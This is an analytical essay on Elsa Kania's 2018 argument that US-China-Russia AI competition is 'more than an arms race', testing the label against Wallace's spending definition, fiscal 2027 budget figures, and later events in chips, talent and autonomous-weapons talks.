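# Elsa Kania's argument that the pursuit of AI is "more than an arms race"

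## What Kania argued in 2018

*The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* is an opinion essay about the competition among the United States, China and Russia over artificial intelligence. Its author, Elsa Kania, is a specialist on the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Defense One, a US publication on national security, ran the essay in April 2018 (sources give the 18th, 19th or 20th). Kania argues that "arms race" is too simple a name for this competition because it fits only the military part of a much larger contest. She accepts that the three militaries are competing, and she closes by warning of the dangers.

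An arms race usually means that two or more rival states rapidly build up their militaries in response to each other, though scholars differ on the exact definition. "AI race" is broader and covers any competition among states or companies to lead in AI, whether or not it involves weapons. Kania's essay is about the phrase "arms race" and about framing, which means describing an issue in terms that stress some aspects over others.

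Kania's background makes her objection more interesting than the same objection from a disarmament campaigner. According to CNAS, she works on China's military strategy, defence innovation and emerging technologies, has a working knowledge of Mandarin, and has testified before the House intelligence committee. She also helped to organise an English translation of the Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI. In January 2020, she was also a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a doctoral student at Harvard. She told Franz-Stefan Gady that month, in an interview for The Diplomat titled *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition*, that she had begun her research because she thought US security officials and analysts consistently underestimated China.

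### Why people were talking about an AI arms race

In July 2015 the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human action (though the exact definition is disputed). More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the launch, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warned that if any major power pushed ahead with such weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". It argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't require expensive materials that are hard to obtain, so every significant military could mass-produce them and some would reach the black market. The letter was warning of an arms race in the ordinary sense, a competition in one class of weapon.

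The phrase was soon used more broadly. On 1 September 2017, in a "science lesson" for the new school year, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world" (Meyer, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, 2017). The Associated Press reported that he also said nobody should hold a monopoly and promised to share Russian know-how. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz credits the "ruler" remark with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. Wired's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017) opened with the same remark.

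Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017 with the memorandum *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Its first task was to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State group, ISIS. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the team started with six people and soon had its technology in use. Its chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, said in 2017 that "we are in an AI arms race". The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* shows that he meant a race "happening in industry" among the five largest internet companies, which is an AI race by the definitions above.

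By the spring of 2018 the label "arms race" was common in headlines about AI. The Wall Street Journal ran Barnes and Chin's *The New Arms Race in AI* (2018) in March, and The Cipher Brief's *Spy, Robot* described China and the United States as "locked" in such a race. On 9 April, however, Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said there might be an AI arms race "but we are not yet in it", as the Center for Public Integrity (2018) reported. He meant this as a complaint, because he thought America's adversaries understood the military uses of machine learning better than the Pentagon did.

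Meanwhile, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter asking the company to withdraw from Maven and promise never to build "warfare technology". Google left the project that year, but *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it dropped its pledge against AI weapons in 2025 and signed a new Pentagon agreement in 2026. The phrase "arms race" is also still in use. In a clip on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), US cabinet secretary Doug Burgum says that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

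### The case against the label

Kania first concedes that "Clearly, there is military competition". The United States, which was ahead, had Project Maven, plans for a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and the Third Offset, a strategy for keeping its military edge through new technology. China's military was working on swarms and on decision aids for submarine crews, and Russia's on smarter missiles and electronic warfare. She lists Israel, India, Japan, Korea, France, Australia and the United Kingdom as also exploring such capabilities, but analyses only the United States, China and Russia. She uses these examples as illustrations and presents no new data. Another example, a researchers' boycott of the South Korean university KAIST over a military AI centre, was already out of date. The organisers had dropped the boycott by 9 April, after the university's president gave assurances, as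 Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018) reported.

Her main argument is that AI is a catch-all name for a range of techniques, not a weapon or a single technology. Much of what militaries want from these techniques is mundane, such as sorting video, defending networks, improving logistics and predicting when a vehicle will need repair. She adds that the techniques were still "nascent and brittle", so fully autonomous weapons were "hardly imminent", and that commanders might not want to give up control anyway. In the 2020 interview she said that, as a result, advances in AI are hard to count or measure, unlike those in more traditional capabilities. Rivals may therefore misjudge the balance between them, which she thought raised the risk of accidents and miscalculation.

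This argument works well against anyone who treats AI as a weapon like a missile. It has less force against the 2015 signatories, who were writing about weapons and defined them. It also leaves open whether there could be an arms race in the things that AI enables. Five months later, Horowitz started from nearly the same premise in *The Algorithms of August* (2018), that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon, but concluded that there would be many AI arms races.

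Kania next argues that the "arms race" label leaves out most of what AI may do to security. She compares AI with electricity and the steam engine, which economists call general-purpose technologies because most of the economy uses them. She suggests that automation could put enough people out of work to destabilise societies, perhaps provoking a "neo-Luddite backlash", and that an uneven spread of the benefits could widen inequality within and between countries. She presents these effects as possibilities and doesn't estimate how many jobs would go or explain how unrest would follow, so her argument shows that the military frame is incomplete but not how much it leaves out.

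Kania then turns to economic strength. She calls AI a "strategic technology" that matters for national competitiveness well beyond the armed forces. The American and Chinese economies stood to gain the most from it. China had plans to lead, while the United States had yet to produce a strategy. Kania recommends that any country seeking an advantage at least train and recruit AI talent and fund long-term basic research. She mentions talent only once more, when she says that scientific progress depends on free flows of ideas, talent and knowledge. She does not discuss where researchers train, what draws them abroad or how visa policy affects them, and readers who find a theory of talent competition in the essay are reading later work into it. (In 2020 she said more, naming hostility to immigration and to scientific expertise as possibly America's greatest disadvantage.) This part of the essay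 also shows that she accepts there is a rivalry and sees it as broader than a military one.

The broad competition in AI also includes a good deal of cooperation. Researchers and companies in the United States and China exchange ideas and people, and Kania thinks both sides can gain. But AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, and China has a national strategy of military-civil fusion for sharing technology and resources between its civilian and military sectors. She therefore says that some exchanges may "merit scrutiny", without saying which. She was more specific in August 2019 on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*. She called fusion "quite aspirational", said that China had modelled parts of it on American practice, and said that Google researchers should not be working with Chinese colleagues on subjects such as target recognition.

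Finally, Kania argued that most attempts to ban AI or limit its spread are infeasible, and that traditional arms control is unlikely to work, because private companies do most of the development, much of it in the open. By 13 April, the week a United Nations expert group was meeting in Geneva, 26 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Kania doubted that states could agree on what to ban or what "human control" means, or that anyone could verify compliance. ISIS was already using cheap commercial drones to gather intelligence and support its fighters from the air. An earlier UN group, on information security, had secured agreement that international law applies in cyberspace but then failed, partly because the great powers wanted different things.

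The 2015 signatories had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same low cost and ease of spread, arguing that governments should ban the weapons before the race began. They pointed out that chemists and biologists had supported successful prohibitions on chemical and biological weapons, a precedent Kania does not address. She disagrees with them partly about timing, since she thinks "this particular Pandora's box is already open", and partly about what a treaty would cover. General-purpose software is hard to stop from spreading, which is a strong reason against banning AI but a weaker one against banning a specified class of weapon.

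This argument is also in some tension with the rest of the essay. Kania writes that no major military is likely to "tie its hands" on capabilities that are so strategic and changing so fast, and that the great powers do not trust one another. That comes close to describing a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. She does not use the term, though Meserole, a Brookings scholar, was applying it to AI at about the same time. Security dilemmas are a standard explanation of how arms races start. Her case against a ban therefore rests partly on how much the military competition resembles an arms race, a label she finds too narrow because of everything outside that competition.

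### From "too simplistic" to "wrong"

Kania concludes in her closing lines that competition in AI "transcends the narrow notion of 'arms race'" and that the risks of rapid advances and military competition "are real". These two conclusions do not depend on each other. Her warning about accidents would stand even if someone showed that AI rivalry meets every scholarly test of an arms race. If the military risks turned out to be small, that would not make "arms race" a good description of what AI does to an economy. The title's phrase "more than an arms race" is also compatible with there being an arms race.

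By August 2019, Kania was less accommodating of the arms-race framing, calling it "really wrong and misleading" for a general-purpose technology whose economic and social effects might outweigh the military ones in the near term. She also had doubts about the word "race". She told the Future of Life Institute that when people asked her who was winning, she would ask what they meant by "who", given how closely American and Chinese research were connected, and by "winning", since a race to build human-level AI is different from a rivalry over who makes better use of AI across the economy.

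In the interview with Gady, Kania said that talk of an AI arms race had left her "absolutely exhausted". She repeated that AI is not a weapons system and that American and Chinese researchers still collaborated extensively. She also argued, as she had not in the 2018 essay, that talk of an arms race distracts attention from the two countries' long-term economic paths, which she regards as the foundation of the rivalry. Her original objection was that the phrase describes the situation badly, which can be checked against the facts. To show that it also does harm by directing attention to the wrong things, she would need evidence about audiences and policymakers, which she did not offer. She still took the military side seriously, telling Gady that AI was "a new direction of military competition" and that the first military to use it fully could gain an edge.

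### What she proposed instead of a ban

Kania proposes measures other than bans to reduce the dangers of military AI. She argues that these systems are brittle and that opponents can hack or deceive them. A failure during a crisis could cause an accident or a miscalculation, and at worst an escalation that neither side intended. Even rivals have an interest in preventing that. She therefore suggests that major militaries commit to testing standards and build in fail-safes or "circuit breakers" that keep people in control. She also suggests that the great powers discuss AI safety and operational risk, and perhaps cooperate to keep these capabilities away from non-state groups. She phrases much of this as a question or with a "might", and does not say who should convene the talks or what the standards should contain.

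Kania's precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without authority. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave top national priority to the programme for NATO-based weapons. In 2018 Kania wrote that the United States had later shared the technology openly to improve safety overall. In an op-ed that Defense One (2020) published on 28 January and CSET also carried, she and Andrew Imbrie wrote, more cautiously, that the United States had "offered to share" the locks. An offer is a weaker precedent than actual sharing, and neither text covers the Soviet response.

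The op-ed followed a longer CSET paper from December 2019, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, in which Imbrie and Kania developed the closing suggestions of the 2018 essay into a programme. They called for common definitions, joint work on testing and validation, and unofficial dialogues that could later feed into official talks on cyber and nuclear issues. They also addressed a problem that the 2018 essay does not mention. Cooperation on safety can prevent accidents, but it may also make a rival's AI more reliable and so help the rival field it sooner. The analogy with nuclear locks is weakest here, because a lock does not make a warhead work better. Help makes a military less dangerous if it would have deployed unreliable systems anyway, but gives it weapons earlier if it would have waited for reliable ones. Imbrie and Kania left open which countries fit each case.

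## Whether AI competition meets the definition of an arms race

Kania did not define "arms race", so readers can't tell from her essay whether the military part of the competition counts as one. Three years later, Paul Scharre, of the same think tank, applied a definition in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He agreed with her that militaries were competing over AI and that this was dangerous, but went further and concluded that there was no AI arms race.

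### Wallace's definition and Scharre's calculation

Scharre took his definition from Michael Wallace's 1979 article *Arms Races and Escalation*, which defines an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of two or more countries. The growth must result from the rivalry itself, not unrelated domestic causes. The countries must also have "roughly comparable" capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%. A country that modernises its forces with a rival in mind is not in an arms race unless its spending grows this fast. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but Scharre notes that they commonly look for an unusually rapid rise in either spending or forces.

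Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions on comparability and interdependence, but he rejected the label "arms race" because military spending on AI was too small. Bloomberg Government had identified about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of a total of over $700 billion. Private investment was much larger, but he argued that counting it would weaken the case for an "arms" race, since most of it does not go into weapons.

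This calculation doesn't quite apply Wallace's test, which measures how fast total military spending is growing on both sides. Scharre's 0.7% is one country's AI spending as a share of its budget in one year. That spending could have been doubling every year and Wallace's test would still not have detected it, because doubling an item of that size adds only 0.7 percentage points to the growth of the total. Scharre's figure is better evidence about scale. In the Anglo-German naval race and the US-Soviet nuclear race, the rivals spent ever larger shares of national wealth, often for little relative gain, and military AI spending in 2020 was far too small to resemble that.

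### The US budget for fiscal 2027

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, 42% more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The Congressional Research Service puts the request at $1.45 trillion, up 44% from the $1.01 trillion enacted for fiscal 2026. Both increases are far above Wallace's 10%.

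The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office the Pentagon created in 2025 to adopt drones and other uncrewed systems faster. Repeating Scharre's calculation gives 54.6 / 1,500, or about 3.6%, five times the share he found. The Pentagon was asking for about 240 times the $225.9 million that the group had received the year before.

The real change is much smaller than that. Scharre's $5 billion estimate covered AI research across the whole department. But most of the DAWG money, $53.6 billion, is for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, so it also pays for things that are not AI, such as airframes and supply lines. The request also includes work that the department previously funded elsewhere. A Pentagon official told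 Task & Purpose that it covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance.

A fairer baseline is the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. The $53.6 billion request is four times that, which is still a very fast increase. But Wallace's test concerns money spent, which a large request can overstate. The group would have up to five years to spend the money, and spreading it evenly would come to about $10.7 billion a year, less than the 2026 request. Officials planned to spend more in the early years and could finish in two, so actual spending might well have jumped.

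All but $1 billion of the DAWG money also depended on reconciliation, which lets the majority party pass budget measures without the other party's votes. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* pointed out in the spring that such a bill was unlikely to pass, and that 2027 could be a one-year surge.

Congress has not yet enacted Donald Trump's request for a $1.5 trillion defence budget. On 1 September it passed a stopgap measure that held the base defence budget at $838.5 billion until 11 December (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). Chris Coons, the senior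 Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, expected a final total closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons: Congress 'Out Of Time' To Do Reconciliation*). On 7 December negotiators still had no deal, and Trump was still asking for $1.5 trillion (Cohen, 2026, *BGOV Budget*).

The growth rate therefore depends on which version one uses:

| Version of the fiscal 2027 budget | Total | Change from $1.01 trillion in fiscal 2026 |
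|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request | $1.45 trillion | +44% |
| Senate committee's bill | $1.07 trillion | +6% |
| Coons's expectation | about $1 trillion | about −1% |

The Senate figure slightly understates the growth because the bill leaves out military construction. Even so, Congress would have to approve about $1.11 trillion to reach Wallace's 10%, and more if growth is adjusted for inflation. Wallace's test counts all military outlays, so the baseline should include the money that Congress provided through reconciliation in 2025. Comparing the Senate bill with only the $838.5 billion base budget would leave that money out and give a much higher rate of 28%.

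DAWG would get much less money under the Senate version. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion for the group. If the committee also kept the $1 billion from the base request, the total would be $4 billion, or about 0.4% of the bill.

### China's budget and the causes of the growth

Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides at once, so even the full $1.5 trillion would have met it for only one side. Defense News' *China amps up its 2026 defense budget by 7%* (2026) reports that China raised its official defence budget by 7% in 2026, to 1.91 trillion yuan (about $277 billion), after three years of 7.2% increases. Growth has been in single digits for 11 years, following many years of double-digit increases, so China's budget came closer to Wallace's threshold before talk of an AI arms race became common than it has since.

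Outside estimates give a similar rate. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) reports that Chinese military spending rose 7.4% in real terms in 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* gives inflation-adjusted figures of $86 billion for 2006 and $335 billion for 2025, an average increase of 7.4% a year. That rate falls between Wallace's normal and arms-race ranges, and it is ordinary for China. Military spending has stayed at or below about 2% of China's economy for more than two decades, so its share has not kept growing.

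China's official figures are incomplete. The US Department of Defense estimated in 2025 that actual spending might be 32 to 63% above the announced budget. This gap affects the level of spending more than the growth rate. In 2002 the department thought actual spending might be as much as four times the official figure, so if both estimates are about right, actual spending has grown more slowly than the official budget.

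The two countries' spending moved in opposite directions in 2025. SIPRI found that US military spending fell 7.5%, mainly because Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine. Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, which roughly makes up for that fall. Russia's spending rose 5.9%, but it was fighting a war.

Competition with China is clearly one cause of the increase in American defence spending, but it would be hard to show that it is the main one. CSIS says that China's growing power has contributed to higher defence spending by the United States and its allies. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as the munitions shortages that US operations in 2026 exposed. A separate White House request in June included about $70 billion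 for defence, and CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* quotes the administration as saying that most of the package was for the Iran war. The Pentagon pointed to Ukraine when it explained the drone money to reporters.

By Wallace's definition, the United States and China are not in an arms race, because their military spending is not growing abnormally at the same time. They are interdependent rivals and, on a generous reading, comparable ones, though the US spent nearly three times as much in 2025 at market exchange rates. This test covers military spending as a whole, so the result would be the same if neither country had any AI.

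### The security dilemma

Scharre instead called the competition a security dilemma. He took the idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis and added Charles Glaser's caution that making a rival less secure isn't bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. It becomes a problem when the rival responds and both countries end up no safer, or worse off.

Scharre described two ways in which this could happen with AI, the first of which concerns the speed of combat. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who later set up Project Maven, asked in 2016 what the United States should do if its competitors' "Terminators" made faster decisions than humans working with machines, even if the decisions were bad. Each military might automate more to keep up, until events moved too fast for commanders to control or for political leaders to stop. Kania had written in 2017 about Chinese thinkers who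 expected a battlefield "singularity" of this kind. Scharre accepted that this would be an arms race in the biological sense, as when predators and prey keep evolving in response to each other with no lasting gain to either.

The other danger is that militaries will deploy systems before testing them properly. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Under pressure to keep to schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. He doesn't think slow military bureaucracies offer much protection. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it still went into production before its first test flight.

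"Security dilemma" fits the facts better than "arms race", partly because its definition is broader. It has no spending threshold and covers almost any two states that alarm each other by arming, whether or not they are in an arms race. It is more useful because it covers dangers that Wallace's test cannot detect. A military can skip testing a cheap system as easily as an expensive one, so a defence budget growing at 6% is not much reassurance about accidents.

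### Whether it matters that AI is not a weapon

Several critics reject the "arms race" label for AI. Heather Roff, then a researcher at Cambridge, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2019 that technological competition across whole economies, as well as in warfare, "is not really an arms race". Mecklin's *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* quotes her and the cyberspace scholar Chris Demchak, who saw AI as accelerating the existing rivalry between China and the United States rather than starting a new arms race. James Lewis, in an essay for the think tank CEPA, argues that creating AI is mostly a business competition among dozens of private companies. He also argues that one could tell who was ahead in earlier arms races by counting battleships or missiles, but that AI has no such measure. He points out that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race"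 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal.

These arguments, like Kania's point that AI is not a weapon, work against calling the whole competition an arms race but work less well against the claim that it contains one. Wallace's definition counts military outlays, which include pay, fuel and software, and does not mention weapons, so whether AI is a weapon does not affect the result. A definition that counts weapons would apply to the equipment that uses AI, not to AI itself. Britain and Germany had a real arms race in battleships that ran on steam, which was also a general-purpose technology, but this did not make the spread of steam engines through factories an arms race. Lewis's point about counting shows that a race in AI-enabled weapons would be hard to measure, not that there isn't one.

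Crispin Rovere took the opposite view in The National Interest in 2020, arguing that the AI race is an arms race. One argument for this is that an arms race can involve any technology useful to militaries, whoever develops it. China's policy of military-civil fusion gives this argument some support. But if potential military use is enough, competition in computer chips, electricity or steel is also an arms race, and the term no longer distinguishes arming from industrial growth. It seems better to define an arms race by what militaries buy and deploy. By that definition, Rovere's claim is too broad, though it may still be true of particular weapons.

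### Whether it is a race at all

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) also object to the word "race". They criticize the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which compares AI to the space race. They argue that the space race had a finish line on the Moon, but AI has none because either country can keep adding capabilities indefinitely. In their view, a country could win permanently only by conquering or disabling the other.

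They also argue that racing ahead helps rivals catch up, because knowledge about AI leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it revealed little about the method, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Companies also copy each other's models by training on their outputs. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had done this with its models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

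The lack of a finish line is a good argument against politicians who promise to win. But it doesn't distinguish AI from earlier arms races, which had no finish line either, as Arbel and Tokson themselves say of superpower arms races. If anything, their argument makes the resemblance closer, because Scharre regards heavy spending that brings no lasting advantage as typical of an arms race.

The point about leaks is stronger for software than for hardware. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because those depend on factories, capital and know-how that is hard to write down. Mass production of military drones depends on some of the same things. Even a short lead can matter a great deal if a war starts while one side has it. Arbel and Tokson also consider the possibility that a self-improving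 AI would make a small lead permanent, but they argue that this would require exponential growth, which shortages of hardware and electricity would probably prevent. If they are wrong, the competition could have something like a finish line.

Horowitz's prediction of many AI arms races avoids most of these problems. In an article that CNAS carried in 2018, he expected many countries, and some violent groups, to develop algorithms for particular military tasks or adapt them from the private sector, rather than a single contest between the United States and China. The war in Ukraine is the clearest candidate for such a race. Arbel and Tokson report that both sides use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission, and a Pentagon general said in April 2026 that drones and the defences against them were changing within weeks. Each side in this military competition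 is responding rapidly to the other, but the two countries are already at war, and arms-race scholars mostly study whether a build-up leads to war.

For the United States and China, there is evidence about only the American side. The Pentagon's funding request for autonomous systems quadrupled in a year, though Congress may provide a different amount. China divides its published military spending into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Equipment reached 42.4% in 2024, the highest share on record, but the figures don't show how much of that was spent on drones or AI. The two countries could be in an arms race over autonomous weapons that isn't visible in their published budgets.

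## How the essay's claims compare with events since 2018

Military budgets are relevant to only part of Kania's essay. She also argued that the competition extends well beyond the military, that countries need talent and basic research to compete, that researchers and companies cooperate extensively across borders, and that rivals who won't accept a ban might still agree on practical safety measures. Events in 2025 and 2026 support her claims about the breadth of the competition and about bans. They count against her account of cross-border cooperation, at least in hardware, and don't settle how important talent is.

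### Competition beyond the military

Private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports both figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field. The American figure is about 21 times what the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. The two sums don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is wide enough to show that most of the money in American AI does not come from the military.

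Private investment is a poorer measure of the balance between the two countries. It leaves out Chinese government spending, and the American lead in investment has not produced a similar lead in models. According to Fudan University, the United States released 61 top-tier models in 2023 and 40 in 2024, while China released 15 each year. Caixin Global (2026) reports the AI Index's latest count as 50 American models and 30 Chinese. The American lead has therefore shrunk from about four to one to less than two to one.

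The gap in quality has also narrowed. MeriTalk reported that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. The percentage is based on scores from Arena, which ranks chatbots by having users compare their answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points in May 2023, when it led the field (Fortune, 2026). As with chess ratings, the difference between two scores predicts how often users will prefer one model to the other, but the zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage gap means little by itself. If the leader has about 1,500 points, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and users would prefer its answers in roughly 56% of comparisons.

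The 2.7% lead is small, though it's hard to say how much larger it used to be. The Next Web compares it with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those gaps are in test scores, while the 2.7% is a percentage of a rating. Companies in both countries have also released newer models since March.

China leads on several other measures. It files 69.7% of the world's AI patents, produces 23.2% of AI publications and installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress because of constraints on their industry and Beijing's policy priorities. The robot figures fit that account. If it is right, a single ranking of chatbots leaves out much of what China is trying to do. Kania made the same criticism of the military framing.

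AI has also spread roughly as her comparison with electricity and the steam engine would suggest. According to Fudan University, about 53% of the world had adopted generative AI within three years, much faster than people took up the personal computer or the internet. There is less evidence so far for her warning about jobs. Caixin Global's digest of the AI Index lists a 20% fall in entry-level jobs, presumably in particular occupations and not the whole economy, alongside productivity gains of 14 to 50%. This fall could be an early sign of the disruption she feared, but it is far less severe than the destabilisation of societies her essay describes.

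Events since 2018 support Kania's claim that the pursuit of AI is broader than a military competition, but that claim takes little evidence to support and doesn't settle whether "arms race" is an accurate label. The United States and China could also be in an arms race however much is invested in civilian AI, because a broad competition can contain narrower ones, as Horowitz argued in his 2018 article for CNAS. Private investment can also have military effects, since a company can raise money to build a chatbot and later sell the underlying model to the Pentagon.

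### Talent and basic research

Kania treated talent and basic research as necessary but not decisive for any country seeking an advantage. The United States' net inflow of AI talent has fallen about 89% from its peak in 2017, the year before the essay.

Fudan University gives the 89% figure as a drop in *net* inflow to the United States, meaning arrivals minus departures, although The Next Web describes it as a drop in migration. Suppose that 1,000 researchers arrive in one year and 500 leave, so the net inflow is 500. If 900 arrive in a later year and 845 leave, the net inflow is 55. That is 89% lower, even though arrivals have fallen by only a tenth. The United States could therefore still be attracting many researchers while losing nearly as many. Its net inflow is still positive, so it is still gaining talent overall, but much more slowly.

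The figure also doesn't identify a cause. Stricter visa rules, scarcer research grants and better jobs elsewhere would all lower it, so the fall doesn't show whether the United States became less welcoming or China and other countries became better places to do research. Because the figure combines researchers of every nationality, it doesn't show whether those who trained in China now tend to stay there. The share who stay would matter most for Kania's argument, since each of them adds to China's workforce rather than that of the United States.

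The loss of talent may have eroded the United States' lead, since the gap between American and Chinese models closed while the net inflow of talent was falling. Chinese research has also become strong, accounting for 41% of top papers according to Caixin Global. But the United States still had the best model in March, and it has far more private investment and 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Nobody can say how much talent, money and computing power each contributed, because all three were changing at once and there are only two countries to compare. A fall in arrivals could also take many years to weaken American laboratories, because researchers who moved to the United States in 2017 may still be working there.

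Talent could therefore be as important as Kania thought, or less important than computing power, and the figures so far fit both.

### Cooperation across borders

Kania's description of cooperation as "robust" and "extensive" no longer fits the hardware trade between the United States and China. On 20 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the most advanced AI chip Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in presenting the export controls as a success, but if he is right about the orders, both countries are now reducing the trade.

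Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres abroad. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in those data centres as well.

This step is evidence both for and against Kania's argument. Washington would have had little reason to restrict such rentals if Chinese companies weren't using them, and their use is the kind of commercial entanglement she described. The entanglement survived eight years of worsening relations, but Washington is now trying to end it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the new curbs to test the thaw between the two governments.

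Knowledge still moves between the United States and China more easily than chips do. When DeepSeek released R1, which briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, it published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone could download and adapt it. American developers can benefit from such a release, but it isn't cooperation in Kania's sense, because the two sides need not work together or even communicate. Companies that train on a rival's outputs without permission also gain knowledge without cooperation.

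Events since 2018 have weakened Kania's claim about the hardware trade but have not settled her claim about researchers. Two universities can keep writing papers together even if their governments stop the trade in processors, so chip controls are weak evidence about joint research.

The chip controls are not proof of an arms race, because they would look much the same if the government had other motives. Bessent gave a security reason when he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said the aim of the wider economic relationship was to "de-risk", not to decouple. Selling China a second-tier chip while withholding better ones could be meant to keep its military behind, or to earn money in its market while protecting American companies from competition there. The curbs on remote access are just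 as ambiguous. A government might impose them only for commercial advantage, or because it feared military-civil fusion and assumed that any company's computing power could end up serving the army. Judging which motive mattered more would require evidence beyond the text of the restrictions, such as records of the officials' deliberations.

### A ban on autonomous weapons

Kania was sceptical of a ban on fully autonomous weapons when 26 states supported one. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* now counts nearly four times as many in favour of a treaty. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because a "legally binding instrument" could also regulate such weapons without banning them all, and the newer count comes from an organisation that campaigns for a treaty. Even so, support has clearly grown a great deal.

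States discuss autonomous weapons under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties met in Geneva in the week of 16 November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the parties will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*).

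This is close to what Kania predicted. She hoped that the UN talks would clarify concepts such as human control, but expected them to struggle because the great powers wanted different things. Her doubts about definitions and verification remain untested, because negotiators never got that far. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but the United States, China and Russia never joined that treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them would do little about the competition Kania described.

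### What Trump and Xi agreed

More hopefully, Kania predicted that great powers might cooperate on AI safety even while they distrusted each other. She based this partly on what she called their shared commitment to "strategic stability". Trump and Xi used the same term in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* cautions that the Chinese formula is as much about politics and economics as about the military balance, so the shared wording is only weak support for her prediction.

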